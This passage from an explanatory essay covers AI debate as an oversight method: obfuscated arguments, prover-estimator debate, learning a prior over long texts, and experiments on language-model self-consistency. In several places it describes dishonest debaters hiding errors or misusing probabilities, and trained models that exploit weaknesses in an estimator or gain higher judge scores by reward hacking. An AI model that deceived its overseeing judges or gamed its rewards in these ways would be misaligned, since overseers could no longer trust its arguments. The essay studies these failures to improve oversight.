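answers from the source of human judgement. For three levels with a sensitivity of 4, 95 per cent accuracy takes at least 58 answers (0.9 × 64). For a text of 2,000 parts that must all hold, it takes at least 1,800. More skilful questioning by the judge therefore can't replace a more stable argument.

A person doesn't have to give all 1,800 answers. The count includes Bob's questions as well as the judge's, and in practice Bob could put his questions to a model of the judge. The earlier contract example worked this way, with a person judging a single step while the models covered the whole argument. This is practical for 2,000 parts but not for a tree too large for the models to write out.

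The result also depends on two assumptions. One is that the statements at the bottom are all different, since 2,000 copies of one statement would need only one check. The other is that debaters know nothing about how human judgement works and can learn about it only by asking questions. If an opponent understands a subject well enough to see where a proof fails, it may not need to search. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could write out human judgement in full, but they leave open whether weaker knowledge of how it works would help.

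### Which explanations are stable

A survey of evidence can be stable if the result isn't close. Suppose the text says that low vaccination usually leads to more flu admissions, and cites 15 of the last 20 winters. At least five of the 15 reports must be wrong for the claim to be false, so the sensitivity is 3. If the text cites only 11 of the 20 winters, one wrong report is enough, and the sensitivity is 11.

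The same is true of a forecast. The change in counting rules that adds about 10 per cent hardly matters if the official expects 50 per cent more admissions this January, but the conclusion depends on it if the expected increase is only 5 per cent. Stability therefore depends on the margin as well as the kind of argument.

Most mathematical proofs are unstable, and a single sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three of its manuscripts. Brown-Cohen and co-authors suggest that debaters could write mathematical claims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This would work well if most important claims fell clearly into one group or the other, which they call an optimistic hope.

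Long causal chains don't fit either group. An account of how one policy affects prices, then wages, then votes may be right only if ten links all hold, which gives it a sensitivity of 10. Lean can't check whether wages really respond to prices, and a survey of evidence for each link still leaves ten places for a fatal error.

Adding separate chains that lead to the same conclusion doesn't necessarily help. Suppose Alice offers three chains of ten links and the rule requires two of them to hold. A false conclusion then needs only two bad links among the 30, one in each of two chains. Bob's chance of picking a bad link is 1 in 15, compared with 1 in 10 for a single chain. The conclusion may well be more likely to be true, but a lie is also easier to hide. Alice would do better to cite direct evidence for the conclusion, such as how votes changed in 30 places that adopted the policy. The text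 would be easier to check, but it would explain less about why the policy had its effect.

The guidebook contains both kinds of argument. If it lists ten traits of a husky, and most of them are enough to identify the breed, an error about one trait does little harm. But confusing kilograms with pounds can lead to the wrong breed, because the weight rule alone decides whether a dog is a husky or a malamute. A developer could favour texts that identify breeds in several ways, but this would restrict the search to knowledge that doesn't depend on a single claim. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments small or robust enough to check like this.

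### Evidence from language models

The 2020 experiments involved people, so it is still unclear how often language models would produce obfuscated arguments under training. Since debate training rewards whatever wins, a model could learn to produce such arguments without intending to deceive anyone. But models might usually recognise a bad step, or the questions developers care about might have stable arguments.

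In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used the prover-estimator method to train two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small language model, on multiple-choice questions about long stories. Larger models judged the final claims, checking each one several times. Guan and Hou trained for up to 100 rounds and updated the estimator every round but the prover only every fifth round, following the theoretical recommendation that the estimator should adapt to the prover. The estimator learned to match its probabilities to the judges' verdicts, and the prover earned rewards for finding the estimator's mistakes and for reaching correct answers.

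The training didn't produce truthful or robust reasoning. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into strategies that conveyed no information. Guan and Hou conclude that rewards that favour honesty in theory don't necessarily produce honest strategies in ordinary training, and they argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure.

The first conclusion is plausible, since the proof doesn't show how to find a suitable Bob. The second is hard to establish with such a small model. Even before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability, which made a few of its scores look perfect. There was also no guarantee that the prover could find stable arguments about the stories, as the theorem requires. The experiment therefore provides more evidence about the difficulty of training than about obfuscation.

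Results with more capable models are better. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, compared two ways of training language models on mathematics with another model as judge. When a single model trained directly on the judge's scores, the scores kept rising, but its accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Debate training could reduce this problem. This is mildly encouraging, because debate training would probably have made accuracy worse if obfuscation had been an easy way to win. But the tasks had known answers, and a model that can solve a problem may also be good at finding errors in other solutions.

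Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, add mathematics to their coding and logic problems and again find that debate beats consultancy once the judge is capable enough. In their earlier transcripts, debate usually helped because the critic named a specific fault that the judge could check. With an obfuscated argument, the critic has no such fault to name. The experiments show that current models can often find errors a weaker judge misses, but provide little evidence about errors the models can't find.

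## Judging whether the whole text is plausible and consistent

The critic that Barnes described on AXRP can argue that an unreasonable passage should lower the plausibility of the whole text, but the search also depends on the size of the reduction. It needs one number, Prior(Z), for each candidate text, including texts in which nobody has found a fault.

That number will usually be tiny. If a text has 2,000 independent parts and each has a 96.6 per cent chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is about 10⁻³⁰. Nobody has an intuitive sense of the difference between 10⁻³⁰ and 10⁻²⁴. Even a person who judged every part perfectly couldn't work out the number from those judgments alone, because it also depends on how the parts are related.

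### Four statements about huskies and one about tomatoes

Geoffrey Irving, who helped develop debate, described this difficulty in notes that became the main part of *Learning the smooth prior* (2022), which he wrote with Evan Hubinger. His example has five statements. Four are near copies that describe a husky as a big, fluffy dog related to or resembling a wolf. The fifth is that tomatoes are usually red. He gives each statement a probability of about 0.9 to keep the arithmetic simple.

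The four husky statements are almost certainly all true or all false, so the chance that all four are true is still about 0.9. The fifth statement, about tomatoes, is unrelated to them, so the chance that all five are true is about 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Someone who treated all five as independent would get 0.9⁵, or 0.59.

In a long text this mistake could change which explanation scores higher. Suppose again that people find the wolf-like description of a husky a thousand times more plausible than the white-pixel rule, which gives it a lead of 6.9 in log probability. If the checker treats every restatement as a separate claim with a probability of 0.9, each one lowers the text's score by about 0.105, and 66 restatements erase the lead. A million-word guidebook might easily describe a husky that often, for example in entries on similar breeds, and it would then score lower than a guidebook that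 gave the white-pixel rule once.

A dishonest critic can make this mistake on purpose, a strategy that Irving compares to "lying with statistics". Suppose the critic picks ten statements about huskies from the guidebook, such as that they have thick coats, tolerate cold and can pull sleds. The judge gives each a probability of 0.9, and the critic multiplies them to get 0.35. If all ten follow from the fact that people bred huskies to work in the cold, the probability that all ten are true may be close to 0.9. The judge's figures were reasonable, but the critic was wrong to multiply them. A dishonest defender could do the reverse and present ten unrelated claims as ten ways of making one point.

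Sorting the statements into groups of near copies would not be enough. A model that generates sentences from internal codes can move gradually from the code for a husky sentence to the code for the tomato sentence, producing many sentences in between that are each closely related to their neighbours. The husky group then has no obvious end. Irving concludes that we cannot assume each statement depends on only a few others. People usually handle this by arguing from a small set of statements whose relations they can think through, but in a debate an adversary may choose the set.

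### Debating the number by halving the text

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied to Irving that ordinary debate might be able to settle the number. His version works like this:

1. The first debater claims that the text has a probability of 10⁻³⁰. It splits the text in half and gives the first half 10⁻¹³. It gives the second half 10⁻¹⁷, on the assumption that the first half is true.
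2. The second debater claims that the right total is 10⁻²⁴, because the second half should get 10⁻¹¹.
3. They split the disputed half in the same way, and continue until they disagree about a single sentence.
4. The first debater argues that the sentence "a husky is a type of dog" has a probability of 0.99, and that nothing else in the text materially changes this.

The assumption in the first step keeps repetition from lowering the result. Once the first husky statement is taken as true, the other three are nearly certain, so the product for the five statements is 0.9 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.9, which is 0.81 again.

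At 20 words a sentence, a million words contain 50,000 sentences, and the debaters reach a single sentence by halving the text 16 times. But their disagreement can shrink with each halving. If they disagree about the probability of the whole text by a factor of a million, spread evenly over the sentences, they differ by a factor of only about 1.0003 on each one. The judge might then have to decide whether a sentence has a probability of 0.9900 or 0.9903, which no person can do. The estimator in prover-estimator debate could similarly spread a small doubt over 99 steps.

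Irving had a different objection. Since a person in Shah's debate judges only one or two statements at the end and the models do the rest, the method can recover the probability of the whole text only if one can calculate it from the probabilities of pairs of statements.

Shah answered that the last step involves more than a pair, since it concerns the probability of one sentence given all the others. A person can't see that probability immediately, so the debaters would have to argue about it. They could quote from the rest of the text, as they would from any large source. If this required a special assumption, he asked, wouldn't debate on ordinary questions require it too?

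Irving didn't think so, because a form of debate that people can judge on one question may have no equivalent for another. Neither he nor Shah could describe what the debate about the last sentence would look like. Shah hadn't thought about it much, but Irving had, and he took his failure to find a procedure as evidence that there may not be one, or at least that finding it would take work.

Shah's answer is persuasive when a short quotation can show the connection. If the first debater claims that nothing else in the guidebook affects the rule about weights over 30, the second can quote part 1,480, which gives the register's unit as pounds. Shah's answer is less persuasive when hundreds of passages each change the probability slightly, because no quotation shows their combined effect. Irving's reply doesn't establish how often such cases would occur.

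### Whether small groups of statements are enough

Irving himself hoped that a looser version of the same idea would hold, which he called the n-way assumption. Under this assumption, there is some number n for which one can calculate the probability of the whole text from the probabilities of all groups of n statements. He didn't say how to do the calculation. Pairs are enough for some mathematical objects. For example, if many quantities follow a joint normal distribution, the distributions of all the pairs determine the distribution of the whole.

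A judge who knows only how likely each pair of statements is can't always tell a text that might be true from one that contradicts itself. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and a text says "the first coin is heads", "the second coin is heads" and "the coins match". Any two of these statements are both true with probability 1/4, and so are all three. If the last statement is changed to "the coins differ", every pair still has probability 1/4, but all three can no longer be true at once.

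Judging larger groups would catch this case, but the number of groups grows quickly. The guidebook's 2,000 parts form about 1.3 billion groups of three. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) draws on older results to describe the general limit. The time needed to check groups of a fixed size for consistency grows at a manageable rate as statements are added, but checking all the statements together is NP-complete, which means no known method is efficient in every case.

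Irving suggested that well-chosen extra statements might make small groups of statements more informative. If someone knows where a random walk was at noon, also knowing its morning path doesn't help them predict its afternoon path. Similarly, a statement that people bred huskies for the cold might account for most of the connection between thick coats and sleds. Irving said his intuition here was vague.

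Shah worried that an assumption that is only roughly true would eventually fail, because more capable models would search more widely for exceptions. Developers could increase n as models improved, or argue that a slightly wrong prior does little harm. Irving replied that some approximations hold against any opponent. For example, some numerical methods have a proven limit on rounding error, so even a highly intelligent opponent can't find an input that causes a larger one. To get a similar guarantee for a text, developers would have to understand how the n-way assumption fails and leave a large enough margin. Irving thought this might be possible, but acknowledged that learning the prior might not work.

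### Contradictions between separate conversations

Some inconsistencies never appear in a single debate. Irving takes an example from the economist Tyler Cowen about the elasticity of supply, which is how strongly production responds to prices. Suppose, as Cowen claims, that economic stimulus makes sense only if supply is elastic and that a higher minimum wage makes sense only if supply is inelastic. (Irving doesn't vouch for the economics.) One person asks a model about stimulus and gets a defense of it based on supply being elastic. A week later, another person asks about the minimum wage and gets a defense of raising it based on supply being inelastic. Each answer looks fine to the person who receives it.

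If both questions came up in one debate, cross-examination would expose the contradiction, because the opponent could go back to the point where the arguments separated and ask whether supply is elastic. Nobody can do this across two separate debates. A critic can at least search for both claims if the explanatory text exists in full, but if a model supplies passages only on request, the two claims might never exist together.

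Irving's more abstract example is a very long ring of statements, each slightly different from the next. Any one debate has room for only a short stretch of the ring, so a debater can exaggerate the probability of whichever stretch is under discussion. Suppose the ring consists of 1,000 rival versions of a claim, at most one of which is true, and each debate covers ten of them. If the debater gives every stretch of ten a 20 per cent chance of containing the true version, each debate sounds reasonable. But the ring divides into 100 such stretches, so their chances add up to 2,000 per cent, when the total can be at most 100 per cent.

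To catch this, Irving suggests sampling around the ring. In this example, the chances that an honest debater gives for the stretches can average at most 1 per cent. A developer who sampled ten stretches at random and got 20 per cent for each would know that the debater was exaggerating, and could train it to give lower figures. This works even if the ring is too long to write out. Like other random checks, though, sampling would probably miss an exaggeration confined to a few stretches.

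This example changed Irving's mind about learning the prior. He began his notes expecting its best version to turn into debate with cross-examination, but by the end he thought it might add something new, a way to check for inconsistencies across all the conversations a model could have.

Hubinger proposed a way for debate to do this too. He would let the opponent examine a copy of the model from before it was given the question, in addition to the saved copy used in Barnes's cross-examination. He calls this cross-examining the zeroth debater. In a debate about stimulus, the opponent could ask the earlier copy about the minimum wage and quote its reply that supply is inelastic against the debater. A debater could then lose one debate because of what it would have said in another. The opponent still has to guess which other question will produce the contradiction, which is easy with stimulus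 and wages but may be very hard in general.

The judge must also be able to see the contradiction. Hubinger pointed out that if an inconsistency is spread too thinly to show to a person, his proposal can't correct it. He suggested that the transcript include pointers, which work like links on a web page. A person who reads a short summary could pass a pointer to a model and ask about the material behind it, without opening most of it. In complexity theory, pointers greatly enlarge the class of problems that methods like amplification can solve, but Hubinger thought the practical consequences were very unclear.

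### Asking only whether a change is an improvement

A commenter on Barnes's proposal had raised a similar difficulty, that claims in a long text may interact in arbitrarily complicated ways. Barnes replied that people may never need to calculate the probability of the whole text, and could judge only whether a change makes it more or less plausible. This goes further than the comparisons of whole texts in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, because the two versions can differ in just one passage.

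The arithmetic supports her. Let R be everything in the text that stays the same, and suppose that an edit replaces passage a with passage b. Then

P(b and R) / P(a and R) = P(b | R) / P(a | R)

The probability of R itself, which could be 10⁻³⁰, cancels out. Repetition is also easier to handle, because a judge who sees four statements about huskies in the guidebook will recognise that a fifth hardly changes the guidebook's plausibility.

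The judge still needs to know how R affects the passage. For example, changing "kilograms" to "pounds" in part 1,480 looks harmless until someone also reads part 655. Barnes's method avoids calculating one enormous product, but it leaves open how a person can judge one statement in light of all the others, a question Shah and Irving couldn't settle. Barnes wasn't sure how serious this problem would be in practice.

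Small mistakes can also build up over a long search. If the search makes 10,000 edits and people overrate each by 0.1 per cent, the final text will seem about 22,000 times more plausible than it should. A developer could test for this by making a series of edits that returns to the original text. The ratios of plausibility after each edit to plausibility before it should multiply to 1, and any other result means the judgements are inconsistent.

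### How far models contradict themselves

Researchers have recently begun to measure this kind of inconsistency by treating a model's probabilities as prices for bets. If the probabilities are inconsistent, someone can combine bets into a Dutch book, a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models about stocks' next-day returns, using 100 combinations of stock and date. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about 14 events built from these ranges. They asked each question in a fresh session, as though it came from a different user.

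In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges and 0.8167 to the two combined. The last figure should have been the sum of the first two, 0.7833. Someone who bet one-third of a unit on each of the two ranges and the same amount against the combination would gain about 0.011 units whatever the stock did.

Andrews and Sarkar measured inconsistency by the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked. This equals the minimum amount by which the most-changed answer must move to make the whole set consistent. The average ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, so making Mistral's 14 answers consistent would typically require moving at least one of them by about 20 percentage points. The models differed much less in accuracy, though the more consistent ones also tended to be more accurate.

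Several of their further results, all from GPT-OSS-120B, bear on a long text:

- Questions that linked two stocks or two days made the answers less consistent, even when the number of questions stayed the same.
- Irrelevant remarks, such as a user's gut feeling that the probability was about 70 per cent, could increase the inconsistency about tenfold.
- Repeating the questions and averaging the answers helped only a little, because 95 per cent of the answers were identical in all five rounds.
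- Asking all 14 questions at once removed almost all of the inconsistency.

The last result suggests that a model can often reconcile its answers if it sees the related questions together. That would help with stimulus and the minimum wage if somebody knew to put them together, but a developer can't put together every question that a million-word text might answer. The experiment also covered only stock returns, and Andrews and Sarkar stress that consistency isn't accuracy, since a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent is perfectly consistent.

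Dragonevskiy found that models' answers differed more between wordings of a question than within a single wording. He asked small models the same factual questions as yes-or-no questions in Russian and as true-or-false questions in English. The guaranteed profit from betting on one version against the other averaged 0.151 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.064 for one with 7 billion, which means the two answers differed by an average of about 30 and 13 percentage points. The larger model was consistent about capital cities but very inconsistent about the heights of mountains and the lengths of rivers.

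He also offers an explanation. Suppose half the writers in a model's training data believe a claim and half reject it, and the two groups tend to write in different styles. A model that predicts text as well as possible should then give the claim a higher probability when a question resembles the believers' writing. More data of the same kind won't remove this difference, because the difference makes the model's predictions better. This could explain the contradiction about elasticity, if questions about stimulus resemble the writing of economists who think supply is elastic.

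### Training models to agree with themselves

Ordinary training scores a model on one input at a time, so it never directly penalises the model for giving answers that contradict each other. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, propose adding a term that scores groups of answers together. They would keep the usual score, because a model could otherwise become consistent trivially, for example by giving every question the same answer.

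Dragonevskiy ran into this problem when he trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with a penalty equal to the profit an opponent could guarantee. Inconsistency between a claim and its negation fell from 0.237 to 0.003, but two of the four runs achieved this at the expense of the truth. One kind of failure was to give every claim a probability of 0.5, and another was to give extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but not with the facts. He then added a penalty for wrong probabilities on claims whose truth was known, with these results:

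| | Before training | Trained on facts only | Both penalties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency between a claim and its negation (median) | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Inconsistency between the two wordings (mean) | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |

Training on facts alone made the model far more accurate and slightly less consistent, though the difference in consistency was small compared with the variation between runs. With both penalties, its answers to the two wordings still differed by about eight percentage points on average. The method was less reliable on the seven-billion-parameter model, where accuracy on new facts in one of the four runs was about 51 per cent, roughly the same as guessing. These results come from one researcher's preprint and from models far smaller than those that would write an explanatory text.

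Models trained to be consistent may also become less so when the wording is unfamiliar. In *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), six models learned to make decisions that fitted their stated probabilities and goals. They did about as well on new subjects as on those used in training, but error rose to between 0.16 and 0.43 when the researchers framed the problems very differently from the training examples. Before training, just mentioning payoffs changed the probabilities the models gave. A debater always has something to gain, so its estimates of plausibility may shift in the same way.

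Training a model on general rules together with particular cases might help with contradictions like the one about elasticity. *Self-CTRL* (2026) rewards a model when its stated rule correctly predicts its separate answers. If the rule and the answers conflict, training can change either one, and the reward doesn't depend on which is correct. If the stated rule is that supply is elastic, training would have to change either that rule or the model's defense of the minimum wage, which assumes the opposite.

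*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) comes closest to the number that Shah and Irving were discussing. It defines a set of answers as coherent if a model can predict each one from the others. A model could estimate this for all 50,000 sentences of the explanatory text, which no person could do. But the score would measure plausibility according to the model, whereas Christiano's objective requires a person's judgement.
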